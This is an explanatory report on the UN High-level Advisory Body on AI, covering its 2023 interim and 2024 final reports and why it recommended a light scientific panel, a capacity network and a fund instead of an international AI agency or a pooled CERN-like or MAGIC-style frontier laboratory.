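# The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI and why it stopped short of joint development

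## How the Advisory Body was set up and what it first proposed (2023)

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 experts convened in October 2023 by António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN). He asked them to propose how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. They published an interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), that December, and a final report with the same title (2024) the following September. In the final report, they recommended seven fairly light institutions, including a scientific panel and a global fund. They did not recommend an international AI agency, and they left any formal pooling of AI research, along the lines of the European physics laboratory CERN, to a possible later bargain between states.

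That last choice bears on the larger question of whether states could develop AI jointly, by pooling money, staff and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), instead of leaving the work to a few companies and the countries that host them. Researchers published several plans for joint development in 2023, while Guterres was preparing the advisory group and choosing its members.

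### From an agency to an advisory body

Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a plan for the UN's work on digital technology. At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* (2023), he announced that he would create the body that autumn. In the same answer he went further, saying he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he liked for being a solid, "knowledge-based institution" with some limited regulatory functions. When a reporter pressed him for details, he added that only Member States (the 193 countries that belong to the UN) could create such an agency, not the UN's own staff.

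He came back to the idea five weeks later, at the Security Council's first debate on AI. In the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he welcomed calls from some Member States for a new UN entity. His list of possible models now included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel. He also gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern: the public already had powerful models, AI tools can cross borders leaving very little trace, unlike nuclear material, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Near the end he said the new entity could "support collaboration on the research and development of AI tools" for sustainable development. This was the closest he came in either appearance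 to proposing joint development, and it was for a specific, rather modest purpose.

These models work quite differently. The IPCC brings scientists together to assess published climate research for governments, but leaves policy choices to the governments. The IAEA inspects states' nuclear programmes and in exchange gives them technical help with peaceful nuclear power. CERN, which Guterres did not mention on either occasion, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and use.

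### Members and terms of reference

Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries, drawing on nominations by Member States and a public call for candidates. The United Nations reported over 2,000 nominations, while the Advisory Body's slides list 1,800 or more nominees from 128 countries. Several members held public office, according to the United Nations list: Omar Sultan Al Olama was the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for AI, Latifa Al-Abdulkarim sat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, and Carme Artigas, one of the two co-chairs, was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI.

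Company staff also served on the body. The other co-chair, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. A Reuters story in Gulf Business, *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023), named three more: Mira Murati and Hiroaki Kitano, then the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Sony, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Any ambitious scheme would have to constrain or absorb the work of these firms. The body had members from the United States, China and Russia as well.

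All the members served in a personal capacity, so a minister's agreement did not commit a government and Murati's did not commit OpenAI. The members later described even their final report as a majority consensus that no individual had to endorse in full. The group could only advise, and Member States would have to negotiate, adopt and pay for anything it proposed.

The UN AI Advisory Body's terms of reference, annexed to its final report, gave it an initial term of one year, a small secretariat in the office of Guterres's technology envoy, and funding from donors outside the regular UN budget. It had to produce two reports. The first, due by the end of December 2023, would analyse the options for international governance. The second, due by the end of August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency to govern AI.

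The word "may" meant that the members could decline to propose an agency and still do what Guterres asked. But they had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures as well as "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Any plan to move AI development out of the hands of companies would have had difficulty meeting that last condition. The terms of reference also do not mention joint research. The agency in question was for governance, so the members had no instruction to consider whether states should build AI together.

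The members also had a political deadline. IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, reported at the time in *UN Secretary-General Launches Advisory Board to Support AI Governance* that Guterres wanted their recommendations to support preparations for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders in September 2024. The recommendations were also meant to inform negotiations on a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation between UN members. An agency with inspectors, or a shared laboratory, would have been hard to design in a year.

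By the launch in October, Guterres's emphasis had shifted slightly. In June he had opened with scientists' warnings of a threat on a par with nuclear war, though he had also warned against letting future catastrophes distract from present harm. In the announcement of the launch, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body* (2023), he started with developing economies, which could use AI for "leapfrogging outdated technologies", and then turned to malicious use "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios".

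### Three meanings of joint development

People use "joint development" for at least three different things, and these differ enormously in what they ask of states.

Shared access is the mildest of the three arrangements. Countries that lack AI tools, compute or training get them through a common fund or programme, while the companies that build the most capable systems carry on as before. In a pooled laboratory, states put money, researchers and compute into one institution that does research for all of them, as CERN's members do for physics. Companies and national programmes can continue alongside it. A single project goes much further, because only one international organisation may build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time).

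*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) sketched versions of the two milder forms. Its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. Its version of shared access, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI and distributes it. The partnership might contract with leading developers for access, or fund them to build what underserved countries need, somewhat as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. More speculatively, the paper suggested that access could reward states that sign up to rules on AI, which is close to the IAEA's bargain.

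They had doubts about both uses. Lack of access is only one obstacle that keeps poorer countries from benefiting, and a Collaborative would need to put substantial resources into education, infrastructure and local business before its models did much good. It could also spread dangerous technology along with useful technology. That risk grows as the plan becomes more ambitious, because systems powerful enough to help defend against dangerous AI would themselves be easy to misuse.

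The same paper describes a pooled laboratory, an "AI Safety Project", which Ho and colleagues modelled on CERN and on ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that a group of states is building in France. It would bring together leading researchers, engineers and a large amount of compute to work on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. The project would rely on leading developers agreeing to provide their models, which looks like the weakest part of the plan. Researchers with deep access could copy a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or figure out how to replicate it, so companies have good reason to refuse. Ho and colleagues suggested restricting membership and dividing up access internally, and noted that some research, such as designing tests for dangerous capabilities, needs no access to the weights. They also worried that the project would pull safety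 researchers away from the companies, where they may do the most good. They concluded that it "remains to be seen" whether such a project would be the best way to make progress on safety.

For the single project, the clearest proposal came in October 2023, the month Guterres launched the Advisory Body. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, called for a treaty that would give one highly secure facility a monopoly on advanced AI ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of work). The plan works through compute:

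- Signatory states would ban every training run outside the facility above a set size. The authors suggested a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.
- Cloud providers would have to block larger runs, and the signatories would verify each other's enforcement.
- Export controls on advanced chips, and on the designs and equipment for making them, would apply to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

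Inside the facility, researchers would begin with models roughly as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest at the time, and look for safer designs with the same abilities. They would move on to more capable systems only once they had proved the existing ones safe. All signatories would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical advances. Miotti and Wasil made the same proposal that month in *Taking control* (2023), with MAGIC as the world's only AGI project, under a global cap on compute.

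Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged several problems. As training methods improve, a fixed compute limit restricts less and less, so it would have to be lowered over time. A single centre might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. Broad membership conflicts with secrecy, so they proposed that many states join the moratorium but few take part in the most advanced research. They explicitly set aside whether a moratorium was politically feasible. This is a big omission for anyone asking what governments might agree to, because the moratorium is what makes MAGIC a single project rather than just a well-guarded laboratory.

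Shared access requires money and some goodwill. A pooled laboratory requires companies to open up their models, or enough public money to train comparable ones. MAGIC would require the United States, China and others to ban some of their own firms' work and let foreigners check compliance. It is hard to see how a group told to respect industry prerogatives could have recommended that, whatever its members privately thought.

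### The interim report

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, and published the interim report on 21 December. They started from the observation that a small number of companies, in an even smaller number of states, held most of the data, compute and talent, and that many communities had had no part in discussions of how to govern AI. In its press release, the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) presented the seven functions of international governance as the centrepiece of the report.

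The choice of functions as the unit was deliberate. The members wanted to settle what international governance has to do before arguing over which institution should do it, or which existing agency it should resemble. They arranged the functions roughly from the least binding to the most:

1. Regularly assess where AI is heading and what it implies.
2. Make the governance efforts of different countries compatible, and ground them in international norms.
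3. Develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote international collaboration on talent, compute, data and open-source models, in support of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 targets that UN members set for 2030.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
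7. Secure compliance and accountability, with binding norms where necessary.

This list begins with work like the IPCC's and ends with inspections like the IAEA's. The fourth and fifth functions cover cooperation on building AI.

The UN AI Advisory Body also divided the functions into smaller tasks and listed them in a table, with an estimate of how long each would take to set up. The members thought the sixth task, "Joint R&D" (research and development), would take 12 to 24 months, compared with more than 36 months for enforcement and verification. On their face, these estimates imply that states could do AI research together at least a year before they could check one another's compliance with rules.

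The timetable for joint R&D makes sense because the members described it as something for those without access to AI tools, which makes it a form of shared access. A single project like MAGIC could not fit that timetable, because it depends on a moratorium that states can verify and enforce, and the same table puts verification and enforcement more than three years out. A modest programme that helps researchers in poorer countries build and adapt models could plausibly start within two years.

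Elsewhere in the interim report, the members cited CERN and ITER as analogies. Both are laboratories where states share equipment too expensive for most of them to build alone, so that passage on its own could suggest that the members had something similar in mind for AI. But the definition in the table is more specific evidence of what they meant, and the press release is consistent with it. The release ties collaboration on data, compute and talent to the SDGs and doesn't mention a shared effort on frontier AI.

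When the members began their consultations, they had described tasks for a possible institution but had not chosen one, and the question of an agency was still open. They asked for comments by 31 March 2024.

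## What the final report recommended (September 2024)

The UN AI Advisory Body consulted on its interim report in the spring of 2024 and published the final one on 19 September. Governments, companies and international organisations had by then written hundreds of guides and principles on AI, but the body thought these efforts left most countries out, did not fit together and often led to little action. Its seven recommendations were meant to close these gaps in representation, coordination and implementation.

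### What the members found missing

To measure representation, the advisory body checked which of the 193 UN Member States were party to each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. These were the principles from the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries) and the G20; the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul; a ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI; the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty; and a statement by G7 ministers. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none, including 48 of the 54 countries in the African group and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group. Every country in the Western group had joined at least one.

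The first of these numbers is less striking than it looks, because the seven countries with a full score are the G7, and other countries had no real way to join a statement by G7 ministers. The 118 is better evidence, though it depends somewhat on the counting rules. The advisory body left out the UN's own work, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, and did not count a country as a party just because it belongs to the European Union or the African Union.

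The final report found poor coordination inside the UN as well as between regions. It listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and another 29 documents specifically about AI, none binding. Different agencies had produced these without an overall strategy.

The report's concerns about implementation included both accountability and practical means. Many countries had national AI strategies but lacked the computers, data and trained people to carry them out. The advisory body's members counted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters in a developing country. They conceded that this was a rough proxy, because most of those clusters lack graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training. They also believed that no existing global fund had the scale or mandate to fix these shortages.

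To prepare the report, the members held 18 "deep dives", expert sessions on single subjects such as health or standards, and received more than 250 written submissions. The technology envoy's office also surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The most common worry was damage to the reliability of information (78%), followed by states' use of AI in armed conflict (75%). Fewer than half were as worried about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own. The office invited people mainly through its own and the members' networks, so the survey mostly reflects the views of experts already close to the process.

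In *UN attempts AI power grab the West is unhappy*, the Washington think tank CEPA called the consultations of early 2024 "seemingly perfunctory" and complained that the advisory body's members had ignored most or all of the feedback.

This complaint is too harsh in at least one respect, because the members added a recommendation on data after respondents said the interim report had neglected it. But the timing gives the complaint some support, because a draft dated 7 July already contained all seven proposals, and the members didn't run their second survey, on the benefits of AI, until August.

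### The panel and the dialogue

The scientific panel would have 30 to 50 experts from different disciplines, serving as volunteers for an initial period of three to five years. Member States could nominate candidates, and experts could put themselves forward. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, and on where scientists agree or need more research. It would also publish a quarterly digest on an area where AI could help with the SDGs, and could issue ad hoc reports on emerging risks or serious gaps in governance.

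The panel would mostly gather and explain other people's research, so it would pool knowledge about AI but not the work of building it. Its main difficulty is that companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The advisory body knew this and hoped that the UN could offer researchers a "safe harbour" for exchanging ideas across companies and countries. But it proposed no power to demand information, so a company could keep a worrying test result private.

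In the policy dialogue, governments would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. They would present their national approaches in one part of each session and hear from companies and civil society in another. One meeting each year might focus on opportunities and the other on risks. Governments would discuss the panel's reports and share AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded what state agencies could handle.

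This sharing would be voluntary, and the threshold is high enough to exclude most near misses and most failures that a company dealt with internally. The members had limited aims for the dialogue. They described global governance of every aspect of AI as "impossible and undesirable", given states' diverging interests. They expected regular meetings to build working relationships between countries that disagree, which could help in a crisis even if the meetings produced no rules.

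Three of the other recommendations are mainly about coordination. Standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, often without agreeing on what words like "fairness" and "safety" mean. An AI standards exchange would keep a register of these standards and identify where new ones were needed. A global AI data framework would provide common definitions, principles and model contracts for sharing training data across borders, without creating new legal rights. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would report to the Secretary-General and support the other bodies.

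### The capacity network and the fund

The remaining two recommendations come closest to states building AI together. The capacity development network would link UN-affiliated centres, ideally with at least one or two in each region. The centres would train public officials to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, data and compute for projects that serve the local public interest. For example, a team in a country with little computing power could apply to use another centre's machines to adapt a model to local conditions. The members also wanted online courses, fellowships at universities and companies, and "sandboxes", controlled environments where developers can test a system before releasing it.

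Part of the reasoning was that computing capacity often sits idle and goes out of date quickly. Centres could get more use out of existing hardware if they shared it by the hour. The members acknowledged that sharing is technically awkward, since different machines do not work together easily and urgent jobs such as weather forecasts must keep their priority.

The global fund would help to pay for the network. Governments, companies and philanthropists could contribute money or gifts in kind, such as computing time, models and training, and an independent board would oversee how the fund used them. The members listed five things for it to support:

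- Shared compute, on which developers from countries without enough of their own could train and fine-tune models (fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular use).
- Sandboxes and tools for testing models.
- Governance and safety solutions that would work in any country.
- Data sets for projects related to the SDGs, and research into combining data and models.
- A repository of models and data sets.

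Users of the shared machines would pay reasonable fees towards running costs. The members wanted the fund to finance its first projects within six months of its creation, which again suggests small projects rather than a large new facility.

### How near this comes to joint development

The members described the network as a catalyst for national and regional capabilities "and not as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data". In the preceding paragraph, however, they wrote that CERN offered useful lessons and imagined a "distributed-CERN" for AI, which sounds like a pooled laboratory. It would have sites in many states and regions and could widen access to AI tools and expertise.

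CERN concentrates these things. Without that concentration, the proposal is for a federation of centres that lend each other machine time and expertise, which is mostly shared access in the terms of the first section. It resembles the Frontier AI Collaborative that Ho and colleagues sketched in 2023, except that it does not include frontier AI.

The members included some joint research in their recommendations. Centres could work together on linking different types of hardware, using data without exposing private information, and combining AI models. Some centres could host computing clusters for developing models, and the fund could support research on applications and on new ways to assess AI. This would be real scientific cooperation, and it takes up the "Joint R&D" task from the interim report. But the models would be small. The members' examples of what the fund might pay for included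 "a minimum shared compute infrastructure for training small to medium-sized models", such as models that train farmers in their local language.

The report also said the fund was not meant to guarantee compute "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". The aim was "to put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every country should have some minimum capacity, however far ahead the leaders were.

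The body stopped short of recommending joint development at least partly by choice, not just for lack of money. In the introduction to the final report, the members contrasted two possible futures: one in which fewer and fewer companies build larger and more powerful models, and one in which many developers build small and medium-sized models that work together and serve a wide range of uses. They wrote that their recommendations were meant to make the second more likely. A pooled laboratory for frontier models would have put public money into the approach they hoped the world would move away from, although it might have reduced the companies' control over it.

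### What the fund could have bought

The members did not give a starting sum for the fund in the final text, describing it only as "relatively modest". Lynch (2024), in *Who will control the internet?*, reported for the development news site Devex that they had privately first proposed a start-up fund of $1 billion and then reduced it to $100 million.

Lynch gave no reason for the cut, but negotiators of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) had already proposed the smaller figure. In a draft dated 15 May, they asked Guterres to set up an AI fund with an initial $100 million from voluntary contributions. They removed the amount in the next draft, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*. The members may have cut their figure and then dropped it to match the negotiations, though this is a guess from the dates.

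The members did publish an estimate that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including gifts in kind from companies. At the bottom of that range, $100 million would last about three and a half months, but it would still have been a lot for the UN to raise. The Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund that the members examined, took in $57.7 million in 2023, and companies had given it only $83,155 in total since 2017. That is a discouraging precedent for a fund that relied partly on company donations. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), Guterres nonetheless returned to a larger figure, suggesting an initial $1 billion to $3 billion.

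In a footnote to the final report, the members wrote that they knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model, using rented GPUs. By their account, owning the chips would have cost many times less. At the rental price, the smaller fund would pay for about 1.4 runs (100 ÷ 70) and the larger one for about 14 (1,000 ÷ 70).

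Both numbers are upper limits for rented compute, because they leave no money for data, testing or staff. They also count only final training runs, and developers spend heavily on experiments before those. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final runs of models it released. At that ratio, a model with a $70 million final run would need about $700 million of compute in total, so the $1 billion fund could have paid for one such model and the $100 million fund for none.

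This is probably too pessimistic for the kind of work the members had in mind. OpenAI was exploring untried methods, while a developer who follows published methods or fine-tunes an existing open model can avoid much of that expense. But it is a reasonable guide to what a shared project at the frontier would face, and frontier costs have risen sharply since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over $100 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

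| Size of fund | $70 million training runs | Share of OpenAI's 2024 research compute | Days of Anthropic's spending, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (reduced start-up figure) | 1.4 | 2% | about 1 |
| $350 million (low estimate of yearly need) | 5 | 7% | about 3 |
| $1 billion (original start-up figure, and high estimate of yearly need) | 14 | 20% | about 9 |

Any of these amounts could have supported a good deal of fine-tuning, training and data collection in countries that had very little of it, but none would have sustained a frontier laboratory. Matching OpenAI's 2024 research compute alone would have cost about $5 billion a year, five times the members' highest estimate for the whole fund.

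## Why it did not recommend an agency or a pooled research project

Near the end of its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body spent several pages on whether the world needs an international AI agency, but only a few sentences on pooled research. The fund its members had in mind was too small to pay for a frontier laboratory, though they did not give this as a reason for not proposing one.

### What the members declined

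Guterres had told the members that they could propose an agency's functions, form and timelines. They replied that they did "not currently recommend establishing such an agency", but they thought AI might one day need an institution with more money and authority. They suggested that it could set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI.

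ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and a member of the body, also told reporters at the launch that the world did not need an agency for now. He added that the members were not saying "that we would never need something like that". They wanted someone to study the possibility.

The advisory body treated pooled research as part of a later deal. It wrote that if rules on AI ever had to be enforceable, a global mechanism might become essential to formalise "red lines", meaning things that states agree nobody may do with AI. That mechanism "might include formal CERN-like commitments for pooling resources", with shared research and benefits "as part of the bargain", which copies the bargain behind the IAEA.

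Under this plan, pooled research has to wait until states agree on red lines and how to inspect for them, which is what they find hardest to agree on. CERN didn't need such an agreement. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (Hausenloy and Dennis, 2023), a working paper for the United Nations University, points out that CERN's members never stopped anyone from building other particle accelerators. States could found a laboratory for AI safety research without first settling any red lines. The advisory body's members did not explain why they tied the two together. Perhaps they saw shared research as something to offer countries that would otherwise gain little from accepting limits.

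In its final report, the Advisory Body did not assess a joint project to build frontier models. It did not estimate the project's cost, ask which states or companies might join, or compare it with leaving the work to companies. It described the concentration of AI in a few firms as a problem, but the remedies it considered were wider access and a larger number of smaller models. The report is weak evidence against a pooled frontier laboratory or a single project such as MAGIC, because the Advisory Body did not reject either on its merits.

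### The reasons they gave

The members' main reasons were that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that Member States had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They said both had become clear in their consultations. They also mentioned the UN's own shortcomings, the practical difficulty of building large international institutions, and "what could realistically be achieved within a year".

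Some of the people the Advisory Body consulted also said that there would be nothing to monitor or enforce until states took on treaty obligations. I think this is the best argument against founding an agency in 2024, and Hausenloy and Dennis had already made it in more detail.

In their account, the IAEA can audit nuclear sites because states agree on what counts as compliance, but there was no such agreement for AI systems. Only a few dozen leading experts were then testing what models could do. A new agency would therefore have had few rules to enforce and few people able to enforce them.

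The one-year test is much weaker because it rules out any institution that takes longer than a year to set up, however badly the world needs it. In the interim report, the same members had estimated that enforcement and verification would take more than 36 months to set up.

Opinion in the consultations also varied more than the members' summary suggests. Some international and civil society organisations had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The members recorded this request elsewhere in the report but did not answer it when they explained their decision. They also chose to concentrate on near-term risks and opportunities. That choice is defensible, but it excluded much of the case for an agency from the start, because proposals like MAGIC mainly concerned systems more capable than those of 2024.

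Before the members' last in-person meeting, in late May 2024, co-chair Carme Artigas said, "I don't think there is room for an agency", according to Notícias ao Minuto's *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July*. She already favoured a small coordination office.

Artigas gave a fuller explanation at a conference that November (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international*). She argued that many treaties and organisations already covered the relevant areas, and that a new body would require a huge reorganisation. Her examples were the Geneva Convention for AI in defence and the World Intellectual Property Organization for intellectual property.

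This argument works against an agency that would regulate every use of AI, since it would overlap with dozens of existing bodies. It is much weaker against one that would only check how companies train and test their most capable models, which neither of her examples covers. Her defence example is also awkward. The final report urged states to follow up on calls for a new treaty on autonomous weapons, so the members evidently thought the existing law of war was incomplete.

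### What governments and UN agencies wanted

The claim that states had little appetite is plausible. In July 2024 Lynch reported that the United States had shared a confidential paper with other Member States, calling any new panels, funds or other mechanisms "premature" until there was a clearer understanding of where existing UN agencies fell short. The US government was therefore objecting to bodies far weaker than an agency with inspectors. Earlier that month it had backed a Chinese resolution on AI and development, but only after China made several concessions, including amending a passage that called for a central UN role in AI governance.

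American opposition mattered more than most countries' because the United States hosts most of the leading developers. An agency could not have inspected them without US consent, and a pooled laboratory would have struggled to get their models or staff.

Other critics worried about UN overreach. David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, told Lynch that he saw nothing inherently wrong with a UN clearing house for AI science. But he expected moving governance to UN headquarters to bring politics into technical decisions and give states more control over them. One observer spoke of "mission creep". Lynch also noted that Member States had never given Guterres an explicit mandate to build a system for governing AI, or the money to do it.

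There was rivalry inside the UN as well. Supporters of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, suspected Gill of seeking authority over the two agencies. These agencies also led the working group behind the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which more than 40 UN entities prepared partly as a contribution to the advisory body's work. The entities recommended building on what the UN already had and warned that anyone borrowing audit methods from aviation, shipping or nuclear energy must allow for the "decentralized nature of AI systems". This is sensible advice, though it came from organisations that could have lost money and authority to a new agency.

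Artigas tried to reassure them at a Geneva briefing on 27 August, saying "We are not trying to do the work of these agencies", according to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). She also told reporters that the members had consulted independent experts for the report and had only shared information with governments. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the final report, which lists Member States' reluctance as a finding of the consultations. The members had briefed governments at least three times between January and April, so they had chances to learn what governments would accept.

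It is unclear how much politics affected the decision. Artigas had ruled out an agency about two months before Lynch reported on the American paper, but the members may well have already known Washington's views. They wrote that they had sometimes hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition" and had resolved to pursue both, but on the agency they chose what seemed feasible.

The body's two rapporteurs, Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, later stressed the importance of agreement itself. In the Taipei Times that October, they presented the Global Digital Compact as proof that there was still hope for cooperation in a fragmented world (Bremmer and Schaake 2024). A proposal that the United States refused to discuss would have put the compact at risk.

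### The nuclear comparison

The members thought the IAEA's methods would not transfer well to AI, though they accepted that AI resembles nuclear energy in some ways. Both can do great good and great harm, and leading scientists were among those calling for limits on both. But nuclear energy depends on well-defined processes and specific materials, and states control much of what is needed. AI is a loose term for many technologies, and companies as well as states have the most powerful systems. The members also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

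This argument is right about people who misuse existing models, but it is less convincing for the training of new frontier models, which is expensive and needs a great deal of specialised hardware. Hausenloy and Dennis noted that only a few countries host the supply chain for the necessary chips, so an agency could perhaps track chips somewhat as the IAEA tracks uranium. The members nearly conceded this in a footnote, observing that any given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive.

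Even with chip tracking, inspectors might need physical access to data centres, which states and companies could refuse. Hausenloy and Dennis added that the IAEA deals with states while companies dominate AI, and that its coordinated research projects take at least one to two years to produce results. They expected the United States to prefer its own regulators, at least at first. These are good reasons to expect inspection to start slowly, but they do not make it impossible.

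The members also mentioned an early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes, which "did not work out as planned". They were probably thinking of President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal that nuclear powers contribute uranium to a stock under international control. The IAEA, founded four years later, never became a major supplier of fuel. The members did not discuss why the plan failed. An explanation would have been useful, because a shared stock of compute would also depend on contributions from the few countries that have the most.

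### The CERN comparison

The members thought CERN was a better model for sharing the benefits of AI because it pools money, talent and infrastructure. They then discounted it in one sentence, saying that AI differs from experimental physics and "requires a more distributed approach".

They gave no evidence for this, and for frontier models it looks wrong. Developers train these models in large computing clusters that few states could afford. The final report contains some of the evidence: two countries had half of the world's hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and the cost of compute had helped to move basic AI research into private companies. Frontier AI looks quite like particle physics in this respect, since most countries can't afford to build the equipment for either alone.

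The sentence makes more sense as a statement of what the members wanted. They mainly wanted access, which many connected centres serve better than one big laboratory. But the fact that they had a different goal does not show that a central laboratory would be bad at frontier research.

Hausenloy and Dennis made a more careful case against the comparison. They distinguished a shared laboratory for safety research from an exclusive one with a legal monopoly on advanced models. They had several objections:

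- CERN's founders joined forces because none of them could do the research alone. Companies could already build frontier models, and had little incentive to do it together.
- A central laboratory might slow safety research down, because different groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress. They suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead.
- Either kind of laboratory would need the support of the main developers and of the countries that host them, above all the United States.
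- Frontier models might run on consumer hardware by the time states had set up an exclusive facility, which would make the monopoly very hard to maintain.

The most serious point is about companies' incentives, which money alone would not fix. The network of laboratories is also a better argument for distributing the work than the one the members gave, at least for safety research. The hardware argument is only half right, because older capabilities do become cheap but the cost of staying at the frontier has risen enormously since 2023. Like CERN's founders, most states now cannot do the work alone, even if the companies can.

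Hausenloy and Dennis also granted that an exclusive laboratory, if it worked, would reduce risk more than a safety laboratory could. A month later, they and a third author published the MAGIC proposal, which set political feasibility aside. Their doubts were mostly about whether states could create such a laboratory, and less about whether states should.

### Aviation, finance and the lessons the members drew

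The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and its counterpart for shipping set standards that national authorities apply. The members thought the comparison with AI was imperfect here too. Planes and ships are well-established technologies, civilian ones are easy to tell from military ones, and the national authorities already exist. None of this holds for general-purpose AI. ICAO is also slow, taking about two years on average to adopt a new standard, according to Hausenloy and Dennis.

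Still, the members drew lessons from all these institutions. They concluded from the IPCC that governments need a shared scientific understanding before they will agree on a response. They admired ICAO because a plane that leaves New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit, and because states can keep out those who don't comply. They saw the value of coordinated monitoring for severe risks in the work of the IAEA, which has safeguards agreements in 182 states. They also saw CERN as a model for giving more countries access to research and training.

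Their most interesting example is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. It operates without a treaty. Its members review one another's compliance, and countries or companies that fall short suffer reputational damage. This suggests that states could start monitoring AI without waiting for a treaty, contrary to what some of those consulted had said. A small group of states with advanced AI industries could have begun with peer review of their own developers. But the Advisory Body's members had just criticised AI governance for leaving out 118 countries, so it would have been odd for them to propose another club founded by the G7.

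### Waiting until the danger is clear

The members wrote that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that starts only once a threat has appeared may "come too late". Yet they made a stronger institution conditional on the risks becoming more serious and more concentrated. If those risks grow quickly, an agency that states start building only after noticing them will probably be ready too late. The members had reason to expect quick growth, since 74% of the experts in their May 2024 survey thought technical change would speed up over the following 18 months.

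Their precedents are not reassuring. They cited the world wars, which led to the modern international system, and the control of chemical weapons, which began with the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. The Chemical Weapons Convention came only in 1993, 94 years after the first Hague Convention and long after the large-scale use of gas in the First World War. The 1975 limits on gene splicing are more hopeful. They tied the required containment to the estimated risk, and in effect prohibited some experiments that nobody could be sure of containing.

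The members had also seen acting early as part of their job. In the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, they interpreted their mandate as including how to prepare institutions for ever faster change.

The members proposed a "watching brief" instead. The scientific panel could commission research on whether the world needed an agency, and governments could use the policy dialogue to share information about serious incidents, as they do through the IAEA and the World Health Organization. In a footnote, the members added that participants in the dialogue might debate a ban on developing uncontrollable systems.

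There is a reasonable case for this, since states are unlikely to accept inspections before they broadly agree on what the danger is, and a trusted panel could help them agree. Hausenloy and Dennis recommended something similar, with the UN building norms and consensus while technical expertise caught up.

But monitoring is only useful if the warning comes early enough to act on. Companies would usually see the first signs, and the panel could not make them share what they saw. The members also suggested including this research in the panel's quarterly digests, which they had designed to cover ways AI could help with the SDGs.

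Lead time is the bigger problem. If verification takes more than three years to set up, as the members had estimated, the panel would have to give its warning more than three years before verification was needed. The members could have shortened this delay without recommending an agency, for example by asking states to draft a treaty in advance or to run trial inspections with willing companies, but they proposed neither.

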